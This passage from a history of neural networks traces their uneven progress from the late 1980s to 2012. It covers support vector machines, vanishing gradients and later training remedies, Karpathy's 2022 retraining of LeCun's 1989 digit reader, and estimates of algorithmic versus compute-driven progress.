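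Two research systems from the same years did things that were hard for rule-based programs. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that took a coarse camera image of the road and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it by backpropagation on a human driver's steering, and it kept a van on real roads. It only steered, and did not plan routes or deal with other traffic.

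In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program whose neural network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. It improved by playing against itself until it was close to the best human players. Self-play produced as many training games as computer time allowed, without human labelling. Few tasks outside games can generate training data this way, which is one reason TD-Gammon did not quickly lead to other strong results.

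### The Navy's list

The US Navy had paid for neural network research since the 1980s, and by the middle of the next decade it wanted to show results. Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995) describes applications at several stages of development:

- **Helicopter gearboxes.** Mark Gluck of Rutgers University trained a network to reproduce the vibrations of healthy gearboxes through a narrow middle layer. It reproduced unfamiliar vibrations badly, and a large mismatch indicated a fault. On a Marine Corps CH-46 it confirmed trouble in a transmission, where engineers then found three possibly serious gear faults that the crew had missed.
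- **Mail sorting.** A reader based on a chip from Intel and Nestor could process up to 50,000 pieces an hour, and in a first test on one bulk mailing it got 99.7% of Canadian postal codes right.
- **Factory inspection.** Pharmaceutical, car and potato-chip manufacturers were using networks to find flaws in their products.
- **Traffic monitoring.** In a test at a live junction, a network detected vehicles with 92% accuracy by day, by night and at dusk. An existing specialised system reached 95% in full daylight or darkness but got much worse at dusk and dawn.

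According to the document, most commercial systems for reading printed text also used a neural network as one component. Contractors wrote much of the document about their own products, so the figures probably show those products at their best. The Intel and Nestor chip is weak evidence for backpropagation because it compared each input with up to 1,024 stored prototypes, so it is fairer to count the list as a success for neural networks broadly defined.

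The Navy's editors called the Intel and Nestor chip the fastest neural network processor, at 25 billion interconnects per second. That is one-fortieth of the speed the DARPA study had predicted single chips would approach by then. Still, the maker of another chip in the same issue claimed the chip could train all of NETtalk in about seven seconds, which had taken a few days in 1987.

Joel Davis, who had made the "shortly" prediction in 1985, was now more careful. He wrote that neural networks were widely used but had "not yet revolutionized" intelligent computing, and suggested that the field was in early adolescence.

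### Why useful was not enough

Research output was also high. *Neural Network Applications* (Wiggins, Engquist and Looper, 1992), a review for the US Air Force, counted well over 100 new applications a year in the proceedings of three conferences. Most were experiments rather than products.

One comparison in the review helps to explain why customers did not rush to switch. Researchers mixed waveforms with noise to make 21 input numbers, trained several methods on 300 examples and tested them on another 5,000. The noise meant that no method could exceed 86% correct. Backpropagation reached 81.6%, but K-means, an old technique that represents each class by a few average examples, reached 82.0%. When the researchers added 19 inputs of pure noise, K-means fell to 53.2% while backpropagation held at 80.5%. The network had learned to ignore the useless inputs, whereas K-means gave every input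 equal importance. A customer who already knew which measurements mattered therefore gained nothing from a network. Networks had an advantage when nobody knew which inputs mattered, as with the raw pixels of a photograph, but they could not yet handle photographs well.

### What slowed

Neural networks failed most clearly on larger images. Understanding AI reports that when LeCun and others tried them on bigger and more complex pictures, the results were poor, and some researchers moved to other projects. An image of a digit at 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input numbers, while even a small colour photograph of 256 by 256 has 196,608. Computers weren't powerful enough, image collections were too small, and deep networks were hard to train.

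General speech recognition, by contrast, advanced without neural networks. IBM had worked since the 1970s on hidden Markov models, which estimate from a large body of text how likely one word is to follow another, and use this to choose between words that sound alike. According to Communications of the ACM, by 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking used the same basic approach to transcribe continuous speech on home computers.

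In 1988, DARPA planned continuous speech recognition as one of the first applications of its neural network funding. Someone who predicted then that neural networks would let personal computers take dictation within about ten years would have been right about the date but wrong about the method. If another method delivers a capability on time, the method that was expected to deliver it then has to outperform a working product.

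Speed also limited networks in this area. Dan Hammerstrom, whose company made one of the chips in the Navy's issue, calculated that a network of 100,000 fully connected units has about 10 billion connections. A good workstation of 1995 could process 10 million connections a second, so one pass would take 1,000 seconds, while speech recognition needs several passes a second.

Funding also became harder to defend. Marc Pelaez, the Chief of Naval Research, said in the same issue that the Navy had "taken a lot of hits" for supporting this kind of basic research. Attendance at AI conferences overall peaked in 1986 and reached its low point around 1999, according to Communications of the ACM. Much of that decline followed the collapse of the market for expert systems, so it is a poor measure of interest in neural networks.

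Neural networks fell out of favour later than the phrase "two decades" suggests. In 1994 David Brée, the professor who led the AI group at Manchester University, named them as the most recent of AI's three "islands of success". *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, gives the best account of when this changed. It describes neural networks as extremely popular in the early 1990s and out of favour for the five years before it was written. That places the start of the decline in research around 1998, when the cheque readers were already in use.

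### Support vector machines

Many researchers moved to support vector machines (SVMs), which sort examples into two classes. Suppose each example is a red or blue dot on a sheet of paper, and a straight line can separate the colours. Usually many lines can, and the perceptron's rule stops at the first one it finds. An SVM finds the line with the widest empty strip around it, so a new dot near the old ones will probably still fall on the correct side. Only the dots at the edge of the strip, called support vectors, determine where the line goes.

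In symbols, the line is w·x + b = 0, where x is an example and each label y is +1 or −1. The strip has width 2/‖w‖, so the widest strip comes from solving

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example.

This problem is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so every correct program reaches the same answer. By contrast, two training runs of a neural network from different starting weights usually end in different local minima. If the colours overlap, an SVM allows some dots inside the strip or on the wrong side, but adds a penalty that grows with how far they intrude.

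A straight line cannot solve the exclusive-or problem, which is why the perceptron failed on it. But if the designer adds a third input, the product AB, the sum A + B − 2AB equals 1 when exactly one of A and B is on and 0 otherwise, so a single threshold is enough. SVMs use this trick on a large scale. An image of a digit with 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and computing them all for every example would be slow. But training needs only the dot products between pairs of these lists, which a function called a kernel can compute without writing the lists out. Here the kernel is (x·z)², the square of the ordinary dot product, which equals the dot product of the two full lists, suitably scaled. The computer therefore only has to multiply 784 pairs of numbers, add the results and square the total.

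Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik introduced the kernel version of the support vector machine in a 1992 paper. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik published the version that tolerates overlap between classes in 1995. Vapnik worked at Bell Labs, as LeCun did.

Researchers had good reasons to prefer SVMs. Training an SVM had a single best solution, which made results easy to reproduce, while Simard and colleagues wrote that people thought neural networks needed "arcane black magic" to train well. SVMs also had theoretical appeal. A History of AI, a popular website, says one could calculate limits on an SVM's errors before building anything. In practice those limits were usually too loose to predict the error rate on a real task, so researchers still compared methods on test data. Most datasets of the time were small, and SVMs did well with few examples because the wide strip made the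 line less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

According to the same website, users could also explain an SVM's decisions to regulators. This is doubtful for SVMs that use a kernel, because each decision is a weighted vote among support vectors in a space that nobody can picture.

SVMs had two drawbacks that mattered little in 2000. The basic method compares every example with every other, so 60,000 examples give 3.6 billion pairs, and ten times as many examples give a hundred times as many. The designer also chooses the kernel beforehand, so an SVM does not learn its own features from raw data the way the hidden units of the 1986 family-tree network did. People therefore had to design the features for photographs by hand.

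SVMs were part of a wider fashion for methods with a clear mathematical basis. Mitchell recalled speakers in the 1990s who took care to say they worked on "principled Bayesian methods", to set themselves apart from engineers adjusting weights by gradient. Bayesian methods reason explicitly with probabilities.

Neural networks were still competitive on the tasks they could handle. Simard and colleagues tested a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and got 0.4% wrong, the best result they knew of. The best SVM they listed got 0.6% wrong, a difference of about 20 errors on the 10,000 test digits. The comparison slightly favoured the network because its training set included digits distorted as if by an unsteady hand, while the SVM's distortions were simpler. With simpler distortions, the network also got 0.6% wrong. An informed reader in 2003 could reasonably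 have concluded that the two methods were equal on small images and that neither was obsolete.

### The return, field by field

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train networks with many layers by preparing one layer at a time. Each layer first learned to model the patterns coming from the layer below, without labels, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network. The work gave the field a name, deep learning, but at first it persuaded only a small group that deep networks were worth another try. The Understanding AI article describes an AI course at Princeton in autumn 2008 that left its writer with the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

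Speech recognition was the first large field to change. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia graphics chips, and he was surprised by how good the results were. He also began a summer project at Microsoft that year. In Metz's account, quoted in Communications of the ACM, he and two graduate students needed only months to match a system that one of the world's largest companies had developed for more than a decade. They had not yet surpassed it, but their speed suggested that there was more to gain. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which was using it for speech recognition on Android phones by 2012.

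In computer vision, SVMs won the annual ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs in 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet, a convolutional network from Hinton's group, won in 2012. The revival thus reached vision about three years after it reached speech recognition.

### How long was the delay?

The answer depends on the task that marks the end of the delay. The table counts from the *Nature* paper of 1986.

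| Endpoint | Reached | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Best results on a set of handwritten ZIP code digits | 1988–89 | 2–3 |
| Backgammon close to the best human players | early 1990s | about 6 |
| Cheque reading in commercial machines | 1996 | 10 |
| Speech recognition that matches an established system | 2009 | 23 |
| Speech recognition on a mass-market phone | 2012 | 26 |
| Best results on photographs of everyday objects | 2012 | 26 |

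Widrow's 1988 forecast that some useful applications would come in the next decade was correct. If the cheque readers are the test, it came true about two years before the decade ended. The scientists who expected computing to change dramatically by 2008 were too early by at least a few years. Both forecasts were about neural networks, so whether "the" forecast for the method was late depends on which one is meant.

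People who describe a delay of a quarter of a century usually count to 2012, when the current boom began. That endpoint is reasonable for an investor who wants to know when the method transformed an industry. But it would have badly misled a bank deciding in 1990 whether to wait for automatic cheque reading, which arrived well before 2012.

The early tasks had small inputs or few possible answers, and in backgammon the program could generate its own examples. Speech and photographs came later and needed much larger inputs, more possible answers and more examples. This order suggests that the size of a task, in inputs and examples, was a better guide to when networks succeeded at it than how difficult it seemed to humans. Backgammon, for example, came early but is far from simple for people. However, six entries chosen with hindsight can't establish a law.

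### The verdict that neural networks were finished

Simard and colleagues report that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, the main conference on neural information processing, pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title correlated with a lower chance of acceptance, while "support vector machines" correlated with a higher one. This may show that reviewers were prejudiced or that the stronger researchers had already moved on. Either way, a young researcher would have concluded that it was better to avoid neural networks.

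Other judgments of neural networks come from memory. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet, wrote in her memoir that most of her colleagues in 2012 saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact". A reader who had spent more than 30 years in symbolic AI commented under the Understanding AI article that they had never thought neural networks capable of anything beyond character recognition. People who remember being surprised may exaggerate how firmly they had believed otherwise, and a low opinion of a method is a weaker claim than a prediction that it will never work. The reader's comment is the clearest example of such a prediction because it limits what neural networks could ever do.

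By the early 2000s, neural networks read digits well but had failed on larger images after more than a decade of work. These results came from networks with tens of thousands of weights, trained on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They showed that people who had expected quick progress in 1988 had the timing wrong. Critics wrongly concluded that the method would fail on larger images however large the networks and datasets became. They made the reverse of the enthusiasts' error in the 1980s by treating a missed date as strong evidence against the method. A missed date is some evidence against a method, but how much depends on whether anyone had good grounds for the date.

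A better test was whether results still improved as computers and datasets grew. In 2003, Simard and colleagues reported that expanding the training set with distorted digits cut the error of a plain two-layer network from 1.6% to 0.7%. Their results were also better than those of similar experiments eight years earlier. One explanation they offered was that hardware had become about 30 times faster, which let them make hundreds of passes through the data. They suspected that some of the tricks that had hurt neural networks' reputation were workarounds for slow computers. This evidence came only from digits, so it did not show how well the method would work on photographs, but it suggested that the method had not reached its limit.

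Another reader of the Understanding AI article defended the critics, arguing that AlexNet's components worked only in combination, so the conventional wisdom had been right. This is a convincing defence of engineers who chose an SVM in 2003, because the combination did not yet exist and they had products to deliver. It is also a fair defence of a student who avoided a topic with ten lean years ahead. It does not justify the belief that networks could never go beyond reading characters, because the missing components were already being developed for other reasons. Nvidia was improving its chips to sell to video game players, and Li's team was collecting its photographs with little thought of neural networks.

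## Why deeper networks were hard to train, and what later techniques changed

Besides graphics chips and large photograph collections, researchers before 2012 lacked a reliable way to train networks with many layers, because plain backpropagation often failed on them. Researchers worked out why between 1991 and 2010, and by 2015 they had several remedies, most of which take only a few lines of code. Many of these remedies would have run on the computers of 1989. If they would also have made neural networks succeed then, the delay came mainly from a shortage of ideas, and nobody could have predicted when it would end by following hardware trends.

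### How the gradient vanishes

During backpropagation, each sigmoid unit multiplies the gradient by a connection weight and by the sigmoid's slope, which is at most 0.25. In a chain of ten such units with every weight equal to 1, the gradient near the input is at most 0.25^10 of the gradient near the output, or less than one millionth. The layers near the output then learn, but those near the input barely change from their random starting weights. The later layers therefore have to learn from features that are still mostly random.

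A higher learning rate doesn't solve this, because a rate that moved the bottom layer would be about a million times too high for the top one. Larger weights don't reliably solve it either. A layer's factor can exceed 1 only if the weight exceeds 4, and a weight that large tends to push the next unit onto the flat part of its curve. If the sending unit's output is 0.5 and the weight is 8, the sum is 4, the slope there is 0.018, and the factor is only 0.14. If biases keep the sums near zero, the factor is 8 × 0.25 = 2, and ten layers multiply the gradient by 1,024. The gradient explodes, and the weights swing back and forth without settling.

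Real layers have many units, so the error reaches each weight along many paths, whose contributions partly add up and partly cancel. This changes the factor for each layer, but the factors still multiply. Unless they stay close to 1, the gradient shrinks or grows exponentially with depth, and backpropagation itself doesn't keep them close to 1.

### Who worked it out

*Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, gave the first formal analysis of why deep networks were hard to train. Schmidhuber, who supervised it, recalls in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) that experiments had already shown the difficulty, and that Hochreiter traced it to vanishing and exploding gradients. The thesis was in German, so presumably few researchers elsewhere read it.

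The problem is worst in recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as part of the next input. This gives them a memory, so they can process a sequence such as a sentence. Backpropagation treats every time step as another layer, so training on a sequence of 100 steps is like training a network 100 layers deep.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, asked whether a recurrent network could learn to remember a single bit. Their test network was one unit connected to itself. It received a few informative inputs, then a stretch of random noise, and at the end it had to report which of two classes the sequence belonged to. Its state followed

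a_t = w · tanh(a_{t−1}) + h_t

where h_t is the input at time t and tanh is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. If w is greater than 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative, and small amounts of noise cannot move it from one to the other. It can therefore store a bit as long as necessary.

The stability that protects the bit also shrinks the gradient, because small disturbances to a stable state die out and the gradient measures the effect of a small disturbance. With w = 1.25, one of the starting weights Bengio and colleagues tested, the unit settles at an output of about 0.71 or −0.71. Each step back in time then multiplies the gradient by 0.62, so after 17 steps only about 0.0003 of it is left. In the experiments, training rarely succeeded once the sequences were long. They also proved that, in general, when a network stores information in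 stable states of this kind, either noise can corrupt the memory or gradient descent cannot train it efficiently.

This result was stronger than a report of failed experiments because it showed that longer training would not be enough. It did not rule out other ways of storing information, and the researchers also proposed some alternatives to plain gradient descent.

A year later, El Hihi and Bengio's *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* noted that hidden Markov models, then the leading method in speech recognition, had a similar weakness. Bengio and Frasconi had already shown in a separate paper that these models relate distant events through a long product of transition probabilities, and that the influence of early events fades much as it does in neural networks. Speech engineers worked around this by using their knowledge of speech to decide beforehand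 what each hidden state meant, such as a particular speech sound.

El Hihi and Bengio blamed "too many products" and added units that changed more slowly, so that information and gradients could cross a long sequence in fewer steps. On artificial sequences of up to 100 steps, networks with several time scales made fewer errors than a network with one. This is weak evidence, though, because guessing the weights at random sometimes worked better than sophisticated methods on such small problems, as Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* notes.

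### What happened inside a deep network

Much later, *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) examined ordinary deep networks in a similar way. Glorot and Bengio trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units and recorded the activity and gradients in every layer. They used three sets of real images and an unlimited supply of computer-generated pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses.

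Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that a deep sigmoid network can stall for a reason beyond the product of small slopes. The lower layers start with random weights and pass on nothing useful, so the output layer does better by ignoring them, and training pushes the activity of the last hidden layer towards zero. A sigmoid curve is almost flat where its output is near zero, so very little of the gradient reaches the lower layers. A network with four hidden layers slowly recovered after about 100 rounds of training, but one with five never did. Tanh units avoid this problem because their curve is steepest at zero.

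The usual starting weights caused another difficulty. Programmers drew them at random from the range −1/√n to 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. With layers of equal size, the variance of the gradient then falls to a third at each layer, even if every unit is on the steepest part of a tanh curve. Ten layers reduce the typical gradient to 1/243 of its size. Glorot and Bengio proposed drawing the weights from a wider range,

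−√6/√(n + m) to √6/√(n + m)

where m is the number of units in the layer above. For layers of equal size, the variance then stays the same from layer to layer.

The table gives their test errors, in percent, for networks with five hidden layers.

| Units and starting weights | Artificial shapes | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs | Small grey photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual | 82.6 | 2.2 | 57.3 | 70.7 |
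| Tanh, usual | 27.2 | 1.8 | 55.9 | 70.6 |
| Tanh, wider range | 15.6 | 1.6 | 52.9 | 68.6 |

The techniques turned a useless network into a fairly good one on the artificial shapes. The best of the three networks still misclassified more than half the colour photographs and two-thirds of the grey ones, even though each set had only ten categories. The colour set had 40,000 training images and the grey set had 90,000, whereas the supply of shapes was unlimited.

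Another of their results suggests that this supply mattered a lot. When they trained the same kind of tanh network on only 100,000 shapes, its error rate was 50.5% instead of 15.6%. A support vector machine trained on the same 100,000 shapes had an error rate of 59.5%. Solving the gradient problem thus gave the network a modest lead over the support vector machine when data was limited, and a large improvement when data was not limited.

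### The remedies

The earliest remedy that is still well known dealt with recurrent networks. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), which adds a memory cell that carries its content forward by simple addition:

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

Here c is the content of the cell, g is new information, and i is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes to set how much of g enters the cell. Because c_{t−1} has a weight of exactly 1, the gradient along the cell neither shrinks nor grows. The gate keeps out noise, so the cell does not rely on a stable state to resist it and avoids the trade-off that Bengio and colleagues had proved. A small LSTM would have run on 1989 computers, since its gates only multiply the number of weights by about three. It solved problems with long sequences but did not help with photographs.

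Layer-by-layer pretraining, which Schmidhuber had used with recurrent networks in 1991 and Hinton's group made famous in 2006, turned out to be unnecessary for many tasks. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al., 2011) reported that networks of rectified linear units reached their best performance without it when they had large labelled datasets.

A rectified linear unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero if it is not. Its slope is therefore 1 or 0, and the slope of an active unit does not shrink the gradient. This removed the sigmoid's factor of at most 0.25 in every layer, but the gradient still passes through the weights, and an inactive unit passes back nothing. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) is therefore somewhat too generous in crediting these units with fixing the vanishing gradient in ordinary deep networks. They also need less arithmetic than a sigmoid,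 which requires an exponential. According to Schmidhuber, rectified linear units date from 1969, so the idea was available but unpopular for most of the delay.

The choice of error measure mattered as well. With squared error, the gradient at a sigmoid output contains the slope y(1 − y). If the correct output is 1 and the network gives 0.01, that slope is about 0.01, and the network gets almost no correction for a very bad answer. Measuring the error by −log of the probability assigned to the correct answer cancels the slope, making the correction about 100 times larger in this case. Glorot and Bengio found that the log measure worked much better for classification, and noted that other researchers had observed the same in 1988.

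Dropout, from 2012, reduces overfitting, which occurs when a network learns chance patterns in its training examples that do not hold for new ones. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so no unit can depend on a few particular others. After training, all units are on. Dropout slows training and does not prevent vanishing gradients, but it reduces errors on new examples when data is scarce. Schmidhuber traces its origin to the stochastic delta rule, a technique from around 1990.

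Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* that a mistaken belief about overfitting also held the field back. Researchers misapplied statistical theory and concluded that any network with very many weights would overfit, so they kept their networks small. This obstacle was separate from the limits of hardware, although researchers without large computers could not easily have tested the belief.

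Two further techniques, both from 2015, made much deeper networks practical. Batch normalisation takes the sums entering a unit across a small batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. This prevents a layer's activity from drifting to a flat part of the curve or growing out of control as the layers below it change. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + F(x) instead of F(x), and its rate of change is 1 + F′(x) instead of F′(x). If F′ is 0.1 in each of ten layers, the ordinary network multiplies the gradient by one ten-billionth, while the residual network multiplies it by about 2.6. The residual connection is another version of the short path that El Hihi and Bengio proposed for sequences twenty years earlier.

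| Technique | Main effect | Date | On 1989 hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic error measure | stronger correction of bad answers | by 1988 | yes |
| LSTM | constant gradient across time steps | 1997 | yes, if small |
| Careful starting weights | similar gradients in all layers at the start | 2010 | yes, at no extra cost |
| Rectified linear units | slope of 1 in active units | 1969; common after 2011 | yes, cheaper than sigmoids |
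| Dropout | less overfitting | 2012; forerunner about 1990 | yes, with longer training |
| Batch normalisation | keeps sums in a useful range | 2015 | yes, but little use in small networks |
| Residual connections | a direct path for the gradient | 2015 | yes, but little use in small networks |

"Yes" in the last column means only that a 1989 computer could have used the technique on a network it could already train. Glorot and Bengio's networks had about five million weights, roughly twenty times as many as a Sun 3 workstation could store by the DARPA study's estimate. A researcher with that workstation could have used their formula on a smaller network but could not have repeated their experiment.

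Leech and colleagues also report an attempt to measure how much new knowledge the later successes needed. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang took for granted what a researcher knew in 2011 and wrote the shortest description they could of a network with 95% accuracy on ImageNet. It took 1,032 bits, about the length of a text message, and the essential additions were batch normalisation and residual connections. The missing ideas could therefore be stated briefly, but that does not make them easy to find, because there are 2^1,032 possible messages of that length and nearly all of them are useless.

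### LeCun's 1989 network, trained again in 2022

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy ran the best direct test of how much the later ideas would have helped. In a March 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, he rebuilt the ZIP code reader that LeCun and his colleagues had published in 1989, then improved it with techniques they didn't have. The exercise has since become course material on the Chameleon research platform, titled *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*.

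The original was a convolutional network with 9,760 weights and about 1,000 units. LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 greyscale images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, and tested it on another 2,007. The 23 passes through the training images took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, compared with about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

The 1989 network got 102 of the test digits wrong, while Karpathy's version got 82 wrong. He couldn't reproduce the result exactly. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank digits from the MNIST set to 16 by 16 pixels and drew the same numbers of training and test images at random. He also had to guess some details, including part of the wiring, which the 1989 paper deliberately left out. The fair comparison is therefore between his own versions, starting from the one with 82 errors.

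He made the changes one after another and kept each as he went on:

1. **Logarithmic error measure.** The network now classified every training image correctly, but test errors went from 82 to 87. It had overfitted.
2. **A newer version of gradient descent.** This method, called AdamW, adjusts the step size for each weight separately and pulls the weights slightly towards zero. Errors fell to 72.
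3. **Shifted images.** Karpathy moved the training images by up to one pixel at random, which gave the network more variety, and raised the number of passes to 60. Errors fell to 43.
4. **Dropout and rectified linear units.** With 80 passes, errors fell to 32.

The total reduction was about 60%, with the same number of weights and the same original images. Training took nearly four times as long, so it would have needed almost 12 days instead of three on the 1989 workstation. Bell Labs could have run the machine for that long.

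Nearly all the gain came from reducing overfitting. Rectified linear units made no substantial difference when Karpathy added them to the original network on their own, presumably because a network with so few layers suffers little from vanishing gradients. LeCun's group had also avoided the worst choices by using tanh units and, on Karpathy's reading of a garbled formula, scaling the starting weights to the number of inputs, much as Glorot and Bengio recommended in 2010.

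Karpathy then increased the training set about sevenfold, to 50,000 images, and trained both the old and the new version on it.

| Test errors out of 2,007 | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 techniques | 82 | 54 |
| Later techniques | 32 | 24 |

For this network, the later techniques reduced errors more than training on seven times as much data did. The extra data removed 28 errors from the old version but only eight from the new one, as one would expect if shifted images and dropout partly make up for a shortage of examples.

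Even if someone had paid to label more data in 1989, training on it would have taken longer. The old version of the network went through the 50,000 images 100 times, about 30 times as many presentations as in the original training. That would have taken roughly three months on the Sun workstation.

With around 82 errors expected, chance alone typically moves the count by about nine, so the changes from 82 to 87 and from 87 to 72 are weak evidence by themselves. The fall from 82 to 32 is far too large to be chance. Karpathy mentions no separate set of images for choosing between changes, so the final count may be low partly because the chosen changes happened to suit these 2,007 digits.

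He also already knew which ideas would work. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find them by trying many that failed, so slow computers delayed the discovery of these ideas as well as their use. Twenty trial runs of 12 days each would have taken eight months on the workstation, but a couple of hours on Karpathy's laptop.

After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a few other recent techniques, but they didn't help much. One was a miniature Transformer, the design behind current language models, which performed worse than the old convolutional network. He concluded that further progress would have required a larger network, so if he had travelled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. He also expected to need more research, because large networks have training problems that small ones don't. He noted that residual connections and normalisation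 mainly help with large networks.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

If such techniques help small networks little, it is misleading to rate a given year's algorithms without saying how much computing power they were used with. Language models provide the most detailed evidence. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out what produced that reduction in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

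They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs only C/f, the gain is f. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements had a gain of less than two. At this scale, all the changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer together gave a gain of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. The total was still below 100 after they added published estimates for techniques they did not test.

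The missing factor of several hundred seems to depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted the same formula to both,

L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

where L measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 14% of the avoidable error from an LSTM and 19% from a Transformer. The difference is small at first but compounds with every further factor of ten.

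The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When this trend is extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total reduction at a factor of 3,360 and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

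If the fitted curves are extended toward less compute, they cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the older LSTM would do at least as well as the Transformer. That point is far outside the measured range, but it is consistent with Karpathy's failure to gain anything from a miniature Transformer.

Their figures for large scale are also extrapolations. The largest networks they trained had 29 million weights, so they had to extend the curves by a factor of tens of thousands to reach 2023 budgets. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000. They may also have missed settings that would help LSTMs scale, since few people have tried it.

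Other evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues let the exponents change in some of their models and found the effect negligible. But they compared published results from many groups, while Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, which can better detect a small difference in slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to test for this scale dependence across budgets but leaves the test to future work. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mostly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements added a factor of 7.5. It also finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Large savings are therefore possible below the frontier, where a strict reading of Gundlach and colleagues implies smaller ones.

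*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the past decade's algorithmic gains came mostly at large scale, but suggests that researchers may have found such algorithms because they had increasingly powerful computers to run them on. If computing power had stood still, they might have found more ways to get good results from small machines. Karpathy's rerun gives this some support, since it showed that a 60% cut in errors was possible on a network of 9,760 weights, and nobody achieved that in 1989.

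Scale can also make a technique obsolete. Dropout was part of Karpathy's last and best change to the digit reader, but Gundlach and colleagues switched it off in all their models because it hurt performance when there was plenty of text. In one comparison, the best LSTM with dropout had an error of 6.5, against 5.9 without it.

This dependence on scale would have misled a researcher in 1989. Someone who invented residual connections that year would have tried them on a network with three or four layers, seen no benefit and probably dropped the idea. Gundlach and colleagues argue that in current research, too, an algorithm that looks poor at small scale may be the better one at large scale.

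### How much of the delay came from missing ideas

Handwritten digit recognition was held back more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of computing power or data. The computers and images available in 1989 were good enough for a network with less than half the errors, which banks would have welcomed. But the original network was already good enough to become a product, so better techniques would have improved an early success rather than made a delayed one possible.

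Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that the compute needed to match AlexNet at classifying photographs fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also put hardware progress at a factor of 32 per decade, so a 44-fold improvement in hardware takes about eleven years. By this rough estimate, someone in 2001 who knew everything researchers knew in 2019 could have matched AlexNet on hardware of similar cost, provided they also had its training images.

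No researcher in 2001 had a dataset like ImageNet, which only appeared in 2009. With the datasets that existed, perfect knowledge of later techniques would have shortened the 26-year wait for AlexNet's result by about three years. With a suitable dataset as well, it would have shortened the wait by about eleven. Both figures are closer to upper limits than to best guesses, because they are based on a researcher in 2001 having seven years' worth of ideas that AlexNet did not use. AlexNet relied on rectified linear units, dropout and altered copies of its training images, all of which programmers in 1989 could have implemented.

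Some new ideas were necessary, because more computing power alone would not have trained the five-layer sigmoid network that never left its flat region. But LeCun's 1989 network already used a good substitute for the sigmoid. Missing ideas therefore explain well under half of the delay for photographs. Slow computers account for part of even that share, because researchers using them could not try many ideas or see which ones would matter in a large network.

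## How far computers and datasets fell short

Slow computers and small datasets delayed photograph recognition more than missing ideas did. Comparing the 1989 digit reader with AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, gives a rough measure of both shortages. Both are convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, and they differ mostly in size. Understanding AI reports few differences in design between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s.

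### The computing gap

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a network. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The DARPA study measured speed in multiply-and-adds, each of which counts as two FLOP.

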